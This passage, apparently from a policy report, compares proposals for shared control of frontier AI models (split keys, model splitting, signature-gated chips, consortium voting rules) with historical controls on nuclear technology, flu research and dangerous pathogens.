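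In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposes spreading the technology among several organisations rather than making access depend on a joint decision. Independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments, would develop defences against dangerous AI. A multilateral body would set common safety rules and might pool computing power. The laboratories would share results with one another but keep many of them from the public. If one country's democracy collapsed, or one laboratory lost control of a system, the other laboratories would have AI of similar strength.

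| Design | Who can block a release | Who gets access | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | The company and its host government | Customers the company chooses, within the host's rules | Shareholders, by selling |
| Forethought's consortium | The United States, or any four other founders | Members, and a restricted paid service for countries that keep its rules | No exit clause in the draft treaty |
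| Bengio's laboratories | The multilateral body, through common rules | The laboratories; industry and universities get safe applications | A laboratory that left would keep what it had built |

The last column matters because a veto does little to restrain a party that can leave and take the system with it. Half of the consortium's data centres would be in the United States. If the American government left, it could keep using them even if the agreement gave it no right to, unless the other members could make the machines or the model useless.

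### Splitting a key

The simplest way to require several parties to agree is to encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among them. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that lets any *k* of *n* holders rebuild a secret, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it.

Suppose the key is the number 42 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it.

1. Someone picks a random curve that has the value 42 at *x* = 0, such as *y* = 42 + 5*x* + 2*x*².
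2. Each holder receives one point on the curve. The values at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 49, 60, 75, 94 and 117.
3. Only one curve of this type passes through any three points, so three holders can work out where it starts. For the first three the sum is 3 × 49 − 3 × 60 + 75 = 42.
4. Two holders are stuck, because for every possible key some curve passes through both their points.

Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so the points don't reveal anything about the key's size. The method already works today, and because a key is short however large the model is, a computer can split it in a fraction of a second.

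However, splitting the key among several holders protects the weights only in storage. To run the model, somebody has to rebuild the key and decrypt the weights, and whoever controls that computer can then copy them and never ask the holders again. The company that trained the model also had the unencrypted weights, and it can't easily prove that it has deleted every copy. Forethought proposes that its consortium encrypt the weights and let six of the nine founders unlock them, but only "if technically feasible".

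A sealed area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, could receive the key and run the model without letting anyone read out the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described using such hardware for shared control as still hypothetical and called for researchers to demonstrate it. The key holders would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Dividing the model

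Another approach is never to put the whole model in one place. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes a setup in which Alice holds the first layer of a model and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the resulting numbers to Bob, who completes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the corrections Alice needs to adjust her layer. Neither can run or train the model if the other refuses.

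This needs little extra computing, but the parties have to communicate at every step. A language model produces its answer one fragment of a word at a time, so if each exchange between two distant data centres took a tenth of a second, it could produce at most ten fragments a second.

The larger danger is that Bob might replace Alice's layer by retraining. To measure how much training this would take, Martic and colleagues trained image-recognition and game-playing models, reset one part of each to random values, and trained them again until they performed as well as before. In many cases this took about 40% as much training as the original. The number of missing weights made little difference, but their position in the model sometimes mattered. Partial recovery often took much less training, and the researchers warned that they had tried only a few methods, so a better one might need less.

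A 40% cost would deter a thief or a small company, but not a large state or a rich developer, the parties that split control is mainly meant to restrain. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found relatively little further work on the idea by 2024.

Secure multiparty computation gives a much stronger guarantee. The parties split every weight into random-looking shares, so that one might hold 12 and the other −5 to represent 7. They can add two hidden numbers by each adding their own shares, but multiplying them requires exchanging messages, and a large model does billions of multiplications for each fragment of text. In 2018, Martic and colleagues put the computing overhead for each multiplication at more than 24 times, and at more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption, which lets one computer calculate on numbers it cannot read.

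Both methods have become faster. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines them and produces answers 1.3 to 9.8 times faster than earlier combined systems. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) cites Mosformer, a three-party system designed to stay secure even when a participant cheats. But according to *SharedRequest* (2026), the amount of computing and communication such systems require still limits their practical use.

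Running a model jointly gets slower as more parties take part. In tests on small networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the delay from under a second to several seconds, not counting the time needed to send data between them. Much of this research also aims to hide a user's questions from the company that runs the model, rather than to require several parties to agree. For now, several governments could jointly run a small model this way, but not a frontier model at a useful speed.

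### Chips that need signatures

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests building a small trusted chip into all new industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if the chip received signatures each week from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.

The signatures would not name a specific machine, so the three bodies could not approve one data centre without approving all of them. Buterin chose this design because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. It also means that the scheme can't be used to decide who gets access. The scheme is meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% in an emergency, for a year or two, while people prepare for a dangerous system.

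A signature requirement for chips could not serve as a brake soon, because chips already in data centres would keep running without signatures. Buterin also calls it a stopgap, since work that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

Requiring all three signatures every week also makes accidental stoppages likely. If each body had a 1% chance of failing to sign in a given week, through a strike, a cyberattack or a quarrel over its budget, the chance of at least one worldwide stoppage in a year would be about 79%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that to about 1.5%, but two bodies could then keep the machines running over the objection of the third.

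### Five holders and a bad request

The same choice arises with any split key. Suppose five holders decide independently, and each agrees to a bad request with probability 0.1 and to a good one with probability 0.9. The earlier jury formula gives the chance that enough of them agree.

| Holders who must agree | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Almost 100% |
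| 2 of 5 | 8% | Almost 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

A single holder would approve 10% of bad requests, and adding holders who can each act alone raises that share. Five laboratories that each have a complete system, as Bengio's might, face this problem if the worry is that somebody publishes the weights. Requiring all five to agree almost eliminates wrongful release but blocks 41% of good requests. Requiring three of the five to agree approves fewer bad requests and blocks fewer good ones than relying on a single holder.

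Even a 0.9% chance of approving a bad request adds up if people can keep asking. After 100 bad requests, each judged independently, there is a 58% chance that the holders have approved at least one. For an irreversible step such as publishing a model's weights, requiring four of five holders to agree may be worth the extra refusals.

These figures depend on the holders being independent, which collusion and political pressure can undermine. The next table keeps the three-of-five rule.

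| What changes | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Two holders always vote together | 2.8% | 97% |
| Three holders always vote together | 10% | 90% |
| A powerful state can order two holders to agree | 27% | Almost 100% |
| A powerful state can order two holders to refuse | 0.1% | 73% |

Once three of the five holders act as one, the other two have no influence on the decision. Forethought's consortium comes uncomfortably close to this, because five of its nine founders belong to the same intelligence alliance and would need only one more country to reach six.

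Holders, like jurors, can also make the same mistake together. If there is a 5% chance that a false intelligence report persuades all five holders, they will approve at least 5% of bad requests, whether the rule requires three approvals or five. The choice of holders therefore matters more than their number. A court, a foreign government and a scientific academy are less likely to make the same mistake than five ministries that read the same briefing.

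### Deadlock and emergencies

When several parties must agree, they may reach a deadlock. Intelsat had a rule to prevent this for some decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the votes needed on top of the American share fell from 12.5% to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it indefinitely.

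An AI consortium could use this rule for its budget. It would be a bad rule for publishing weights, because anyone who wanted a release would only have to wait. Deadlock over a release is also less harmful than deadlock over a budget, since the holders can still publish later.

Emergencies are a harder problem for a rule that several parties must agree. Lutnick needed only three days in June, and six governments might take longer than that to reach agreement. Bostrom expects AI to develop at some stages too fast for ordinary rule-making, and he compares the people in charge to field commanders, who have to use their own judgement.

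The holders could make it easier to stop a system than to start one. For example, any one of the five could suspend a model for 72 hours, after which it would restart unless three of them voted to keep it off. If each holder independently had a 10% chance of wrongly calling for a stop, there would be a 41% chance of a false alarm suspending the model, but only a 0.9% chance of the suspension lasting beyond three days. Countries that share dual-key nuclear weapons accept a similar imbalance, since either can prevent a launch but neither can fire alone.

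This does not help when an emergency calls for more access. A hospital under attack may need a restricted model within hours. Neither governments nor juries could vote on thousands of individual users, so a developer or agency would still make most access decisions, under rules it could not change alone.

### A cartel of holders

Parties that can restrain one another may still agree to exploit everyone else. Members of Forethought's consortium would ban frontier training outside it without the consortium's permission. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Those that complied would get a share of the profits, a restricted service and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought admits that its list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks a wider group would be less feasible.

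The promise depends on the members' willingness to keep it, because the countries it protects would have too few votes to enforce it. A few seats for outsiders, with a veto over uses of AI against other states, would be worth more to them than a share of the profits. The United States might well refuse to join on those terms.

Bostrom's plan gives more people a share of ownership, but in proportion to their wealth. He defends it by comparing it with a project owned by the US government, which would exclude 95.8% of humanity. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person has everything, he puts the government project at about 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Ownership would be very unequal in both cases, and a small shareholder has practically no influence over which customers a company serves.

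A cartel also needs to control supply. China is not among the founding members in Forethought's proposal, though it could buy shares. A joint key would protect very little while Chinese companies kept publishing models only months behind the frontier.

### Seizure by the host state

The host state has soldiers and police near the data centres, while the other parties have only their keys and signatures. If the host seized the machines while a model was running on ordinary hardware, it could copy the decrypted weights. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to an off switch in each data centre. In Bostrom's version, the machines stop unless messages keep arriving, which makes the switch harder to defeat by cutting a cable. But neither switch would stop a copy that the host had already moved to computers without one.

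Legal promises are another safeguard. Bostrom doubts that treaties are the strongest kind, because Congress can override one with a later statute. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 to share their atomic research, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Bostrom trusts property rights more, since the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue. He also expects rich and influential investors to resist a seizure.

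The events of 2026 suggest that a government may be able to control access to AI systems without seizing anything. Lutnick's June letter took no property from Anthropic's shareholders, but for more than two weeks Anthropic could not offer its best models to anyone. A constitutional right to compensation protects the value of an investment much better than it protects investors' say over who uses the product.

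Export law could also obstruct split control. An American company might need a licence to hand part of a model to a Dutch or Japanese holder. The US government could then decide whether the other parties received the means to restrain it. Foreign governments would have more leverage if they insisted on receiving their keys and testing the off switches before supplying the money and chips to train the model.

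## Lessons from nuclear technology

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the technology under international control. Other countries would have to open their mines and laboratories first, and trust the Americans to give up their bombs later.

### International ownership

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that use control would fail. Under use control, every country could develop atomic energy, but bombs would be forbidden and inspectors would check for compliance. Making fuel and making bombs require much of the same work, so a country with its own plants could turn to weapons at any time. Checking a single plant for enriching uranium (concentrating the rare form that bombs need) might take 300 inspectors. Inspectors who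 did no research might also fail to recognise a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed controlling access instead. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the uranium mines and production plants, and nobody else could do research on atomic explosives. Countries could do other research and run power stations under licence, but they would lose the legal right to do the dangerous work themselves. Inspectors would no longer have to guess what a country meant to do with an enrichment plant, because having one would break the rules. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

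The plan depended partly on "denaturing", which meant treating nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is not technically possible, though people believed it was at the time. The licensed power stations would have been more dangerous than the consultants thought.

Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. In the speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said no great power should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

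Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would remain. Gromyko's plan prohibited one use of the technology but left mines and plants under national control, an arrangement the American consultants had rejected. On December 30 the commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, according to Kihss (1946) in the New York Herald Tribune. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not succeed without Soviet agreement.

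### Why the negotiations failed

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could safely make the first concession. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, which would have shown the Americans what the Soviet Union had while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared this to asking the Soviets to reveal their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Gromyko's timetable would have required the United States to disarm before it knew whether the Soviets were building a bomb.

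Inspection caused a similar problem. Checks thorough enough to reassure American officials would also have shown American planners which Soviet factories to bomb. Acheson's committee also estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed even if officials had handled them better. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Soviet documents published by the University of Maryland suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think a deal was possible or even desirable.

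American officials had also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. In 1944 the government's leading science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted a lead of three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, believed Soviet industry was too backward and Soviet uranium too poor for the Soviets to catch up that quickly. Officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to trade it away. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

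Zaidi and Dafoe infer that a frightening technology can briefly turn radical proposals into official policy, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. They warn against reading too much into one case, especially one that came just after a world war. In a review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) cites a lesson from Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not think a plan is fair if it preserves one country's lead. Forethought's proposed AI consortium has this weakness because the United States would hold most of the shares.

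### The Atomic Energy Act and the allies

While the talks were going on, Congress moved in the opposite direction. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946, transferred control of the technology from the Army to a civilian commission. FAS's *Security Classification of Information* describes how the Act kept the strict secrecy of the wartime project and created a category of protected information called Restricted Data. Even Britain and Canada lost access, although they had contributed technology and scientists to the American bomb.

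The law delayed Britain, but British scientists built their own bomb and tested it in October 1952. Congress had begun to allow some sharing again a year earlier, in *Public Law 235*, and the two countries resumed close cooperation in 1958. The United States had offended an ally and made it repeat expensive work without preventing it from getting the bomb. Foreign users of Anthropic's models were in a position similar to Britain's in June 2026.

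Secrecy worked poorly against the Soviet Union as well. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed it information from inside the bomb project. The US government published a semi-technical account, the Smyth Report, six days after it bombed Hiroshima, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. But a country that knew how a bomb worked still had most of the work to do. In 1946 the Soviet Union was struggling to build its first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale, and one historian estimates that its programme cost more than the American one.

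### Civilian help in exchange for inspection

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a different exchange, later called Atoms for Peace. Countries would get help with nuclear power and research, and an international agency would check that they used it peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Unlike the Authority proposed in 1946, it does not own the world's uranium. Countries run their own plants, and IAEA inspectors count the nuclear material to see whether any is missing. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb.

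The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) extended this bargain to nearly every country. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes other countries' objection that they were giving something up and getting nothing in return. The superpowers added a promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspection and agree never to acquire them. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

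In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although about 40 could build them. That is far fewer than Kennedy feared, but his warning is a poor measure of what would have happened without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many countries also had less need for a bomb because an ally with nuclear weapons had promised to defend them.

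The evidence on civilian nuclear assistance is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received it were more likely to seek and acquire weapons, presumably because they had learned useful skills. One of these studies also found that joining the NPT made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. But countries that don't want a bomb are more likely to join, so the treaty may explain only part of the difference.

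### India, the suppliers and A. Q. Khan

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India called the test a peaceful explosion. The suppliers had relied on India's promise to use the technology peacefully, and they disagreed with India about what that promise meant.

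Exporting countries responded by tightening access. They began meeting in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which lists equipment that members should sell only under IAEA inspection. Most major suppliers also came to require customers to join non-proliferation agreements. The group can make exceptions, though. In 2008 it exempted India at the urging of the United States, which shows that a group controlling access can favor its friends as much as a single gatekeeper can.

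The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan bypassed the suppliers. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that had access to designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He took the designs to Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through workshops and middlemen in several countries. The firm had given Khan access as an employee, and customs checks could not stop him from using what he had learned there.

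Libya's experience shows why controls on equipment mattered even after a country had bought bomb designs. Libya had also bought centrifuge parts, but it was nowhere near having a weapon when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying more parts in October 2003. It gave up its weapons programme two months later. A buyer of stolen nuclear plans still needs thousands of precise components, and any delivery could expose the programme.

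### Inspection and enforcement

Inspectors have also missed secret nuclear work, including Iran's, which an Iranian opposition group exposed in 2002. The IAEA then inspected the sites, found violations and reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and closer monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran later began to exceed the limits.

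*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from the IAEA and four other security arrangements. It concludes that an AI agreement would need strong powers of inspection, benefits for countries that join, and technical staff who can keep up with the field. It also notes that the IAEA cannot punish anyone. The agency's board, on which 13 of 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, can only refer a case to the Security Council. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons can demand an inspection at 12 hours' notice, but Russian vetoes in the Security Council protected Syria when it went on using such weapons.

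Baruch's critics argued that the veto hardly mattered, because the only real response to a violation would be war, and countries could go to war without a vote. The Syrian case suggests that Baruch was partly right, because sanctions are a serious penalty short of war and a veto can block them. An AI agreement that left penalties to the Security Council would let the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, veto penalties against themselves.

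Inspections also depend on countries continuing to admit inspectors. Russia halted inspections under the New START arms treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* quotes Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, as calling the non-proliferation regime "one of the last points of stability that we have", while conceding that it had failed to stop several countries from getting the bomb.

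### Sharing technology to prevent a race

Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to ask when an exchange like the NPT's could prevent an AI race. Two states, a leader and a laggard, are trying to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. In each period, a state can spend 1 unit on research, which may produce a discovery, and any discovery might be the breakthrough. Research can also cause an accident that harms both states.

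The leader and the laggard can make a deal in which the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. If either cheats, both go back to racing.

In one of the paper's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 units a period to a leader who keeps it, or 0.45 to each state if they share it. Each state's research causes expected accident losses of 0.25 a period to both states, so in a race each can expect to lose 0.5 a period to accidents. The deal to share discoveries halves this loss. The winner of the race gains 1 unit a period and the loser loses 4. The result depends on how many discoveries separate the two states.

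| Gap | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would share | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 | Would share | Would stop | Deal |
| 3 or more | Prefers to race | Would stop | Race |

A leader will share technology with a laggard that agrees to stop racing only when the gap between them is moderate. A laggard close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader far ahead has too little to fear to make concessions. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and see it in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the superpowers made concessions because several countries were within about a decade of a bomb. In their model, if losing the race does only 1 unit of harm instead of 4, the leader refuses to share however large or small the gap is.

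The leader could pay the laggard to stop instead, but in some cases the laggard would refuse. It can foresee that the gap would grow while the payments continued, until it was no longer a threat and the leader could stop paying. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. In some versions, this arrangement holds even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is secretly doing research.

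The model shows why a deal might hold without an enforcer, but real states would not know the numbers, and more than two would be racing. It also ends at the breakthrough, when the laggard has given up the most powerful technology and nothing in the deal limits how the leader uses it. Stafford and Trager say such limits are beyond the scope of their model. The NPT has a similar gap, because IAEA inspectors do not check how the five recognised nuclear powers plan to use their weapons.

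### Locks, keys and the president

Nuclear powers have their own controls over use. In 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe where allied forces kept American bombs, and found some of the bombs very lightly guarded. Two years later Kennedy ordered the military to fit weapons there with permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without the code from arming the weapon. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong guesses. So soldiers can have custody of a bomb without being able to use it.

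The two-person rule prevents one person from acting alone. In an American launch centre for land-based missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew elsewhere normally has to do the same.

Britain and the United States applied this idea to governments. From 1959 to 1963, the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles in England. A British officer had the key that launched the missile, and an American officer had the key that armed the warhead. Britain later chose not to require an outside code to launch its own submarine missiles, so that an enemy couldn't prevent retaliation by destroying London. The submarine's crew still needs an order from the prime minister.

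Despite these arrangements, the US president can order an attack with American nuclear weapons without the consent of Congress, the defence secretary or any general. Once officers have checked that the order came from the president, the codes that unlock the weapons are released. The locks and paired keys make it very hard for anyone but the president to start a nuclear war, but they do not require anyone to approve the president's decision.

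Defenders of the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike point out that a missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, which leaves little time for a committee to decide, and that the arrangement keeps generals from launching weapons on their own. But the argument about speed doesn't apply when the United States is considering a first strike, and some members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before one. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, told senators in 2017 that officers could refuse an illegal order, but this is a weak check if they have only minutes to decide whether an order is illegal.

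Access to nuclear weapons is among the most strictly controlled in the world, through treaties, inspectors, export lists, guards and coded locks. Yet the American president alone can order the use of thousands of these weapons. Similarly, a government could vet every user of a frontier AI model and guard its weights perfectly, but still leave a president or a chief executive free to use it without anyone else's agreement. Splitting the keys to a model between people would require a second person to consent to its use, a safeguard that American nuclear weapons lack.

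Some researchers have proposed permissive action links, the locks used on nuclear weapons, for AI. Hatz cites Ding's study of when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals. Ding found that complex devices are harder to share than simple ones because engineers have to work together closely and each side risks revealing secrets. A lock for AI models would probably be complex, so rival countries might find it hard to adopt the same one.

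### Scarce material

Barnard and colleagues believed atomic energy could be controlled because only uranium could start a chain reaction. They wrote that the problem would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium in AI. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

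The comparison between AI and nuclear technology holds best for training the largest models. It gets weaker as matching any given capability becomes cheaper, as Toner argues. Groves underestimated the Soviet Union's access to uranium, and anyone who relies on a rival being unable to make good chips could make a similar mistake.

### Visible facilities

Enrichment plants and reactors are large, and other countries can detect a nuclear test from far away, yet Iran hid part of its programme for years. Data centres for frontier training are also large and use a great deal of electricity, but from outside they look much the same whether they are training a dangerous model or streaming films. Baker, whom Hatz also reviews, thinks that checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in time.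 This would help to detect training, but would be much less useful once a model was finished and could run on far fewer machines.

### Ease of copying

The analogy between nuclear technology and AI is weakest when it comes to theft. The Soviet Union had stolen information and a published American account, and still needed four years and an enormous industrial effort to build a bomb. Libya bought plans and failed. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would take a little over six hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. IAEA inspectors can notice that eight kilograms of plutonium are missing, but an inventory would not reveal that somebody had copied a file, because the owner would still have the original.

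Hatz notes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA might therefore be able to monitor large training runs, but it could not account for every copy of a model the way inspectors account for plutonium.

### Civilian value

In 1946 nobody knew what atomic energy would be worth to the economy. AI was already an important commercial technology when Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021, and more than a billion people now use it. AI's commercial value gives the leading countries more to offer in an exchange, but it also means that everyone else would give up more by accepting restraint. In Stafford and Trager's model, if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, a deal is impossible however large or small the gap between the two states, because neither will give those discoveries up.

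Peaceful and dangerous work are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without an enrichment plant, so suppliers can provide power stations while withholding enrichment plants. With AI, attackers and defenders often need the same help.

Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+" for AI, which Hatz describes as combining limits on the spread of advanced systems with shared benefits and norms about their use. The norms would be the hardest part to enforce because the countries with the most advanced AI would have to let others check how they used it, which the five recognised nuclear powers have never done with their weapons.

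## Lessons from biology, encryption and satellite navigation

Governments and research institutions have also tried to control who could read flu research, handle dangerous germs, study human genetic data, use strong encryption and get precise positions from satellites. The controls on germs and genetic data are still in force. Officials never managed to restrict the flu research, and in 2000 they gave up most of the controls on encryption and satellite navigation.

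### The H5N1 flu papers

In 2011 two research groups with US government funding created H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but by May 2012 it had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012). Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*. The results could help health officials watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds, but they could also help someone make a weapon.

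The journals made the final decision on publication. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice, but neither the board nor the health department could forbid publication. On November 21, 2011, the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish only the conclusions and share the methods and data with approved scientists and health officials. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the board had never recommended a restriction before.

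Officials promised a secure channel for the approved readers. None existed, although researchers had seen the need for one about five years earlier, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. Someone would have had to store the withheld pages, decide who qualified to read them, and punish anyone who passed them on. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 agreed that nobody could arrange this quickly across so many countries. Their report, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), adds that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details anyway, because the methods were not new.

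Export law made selective sharing even harder. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that basic research is exempt from export controls only while scientists share it openly. Once the two groups agreed to limit access, US and Dutch controls applied. Foreign experts who attended the board's next meeting could read the revised papers only under special licences, and had to return their copies. Limiting access could also have damaged an international agreement under which countries share flu samples in return for benefits from the research.

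When the board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, members learned that selective sharing was not possible, so they could only recommend publishing everything or nothing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of Fouchier's. The majority said in the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and airborne, and that the data could help health officials. The minority thought people could misuse Fouchier's data immediately, but health officials would not benefit soon because monitoring of wild viruses was too poor. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

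The reversal is weak evidence that full publication was the safest choice, since several members still preferred controlled access. The board was also not fully independent, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran it and had funded the flu research. One member, Michael Imperiale, admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending a funder, but said he followed his conscience.

AI developers have an advantage over the flu researchers because they already have a way to give selected people access. Testers use Mythos on Anthropic's servers and never get a copy of the model, whereas a scientist who has read a method can repeat it to anyone. A government can still use export law to cut off that access, as the US government did with its directive to Anthropic in June 2026.

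### The Select Agent Program

Germs are easier to restrict than information about them. The US government regulates a list of dangerous microbes and toxins, called select agents, which includes the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. A 1996 law covered transfers of these agents between laboratories. Congress extended the rules to possession after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people.

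An organisation must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Agriculture Department's inspection service. The FBI checks everyone who will have access and excludes, among others, fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes. The programme also controls use to some extent by requiring separate approval for certain experiments.

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with active security checks. It denied access to 18 people and carried out 196 inspections. Nobody reported a theft. Of nine reported losses, eight turned out to be record-keeping problems, and the organisation recovered the material in the ninth. None of the 273 possible releases reported that year made anyone ill.

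These are good results, but they rely partly on laboratories reporting their own mistakes, and background checks do little to stop a trusted employee who later turns to crime. The 2001 anthrax letters may be an example. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax legally, had sent them. He died before a trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

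The controls have also made research more expensive. A 2010 study of anthrax and Ebola research by Dias, Casman and colleagues found that the number of papers and authors grew after the rules became stricter in 2002, but that each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in US research funding. Biodefence spending rose sharply in the same period, so the rules may not explain the whole increase. A 2010 executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, acknowledged that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research or other legitimate activities". It told officials to put the most dangerous agents in a separate group, called Tier 1, so they could concentrate on them.

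AI developers could copy this approach for their most dangerous systems. Inspectors could visit a few hundred organisations that use an unrestricted hacking model, but not every customer of a public chatbot. They would also need to watch what approved staff do.

### DNA-synthesis screening

A person who can order a virus's DNA may not need to get the virus from a registered laboratory, so many companies that make DNA check both the order and the customer. They compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and ask more questions if it matches one.

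*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes how suppliers check customers more strictly when the sequence ordered is riskier. For a harmless sequence, a supplier may confirm only that the customer belongs to a suitable institution. For a sequence that resembles a pathogen, it often asks for documents about the institution and signed approval from its biosafety officer. Screening thus combines use control with access control, and most customers never face the stricter checks.

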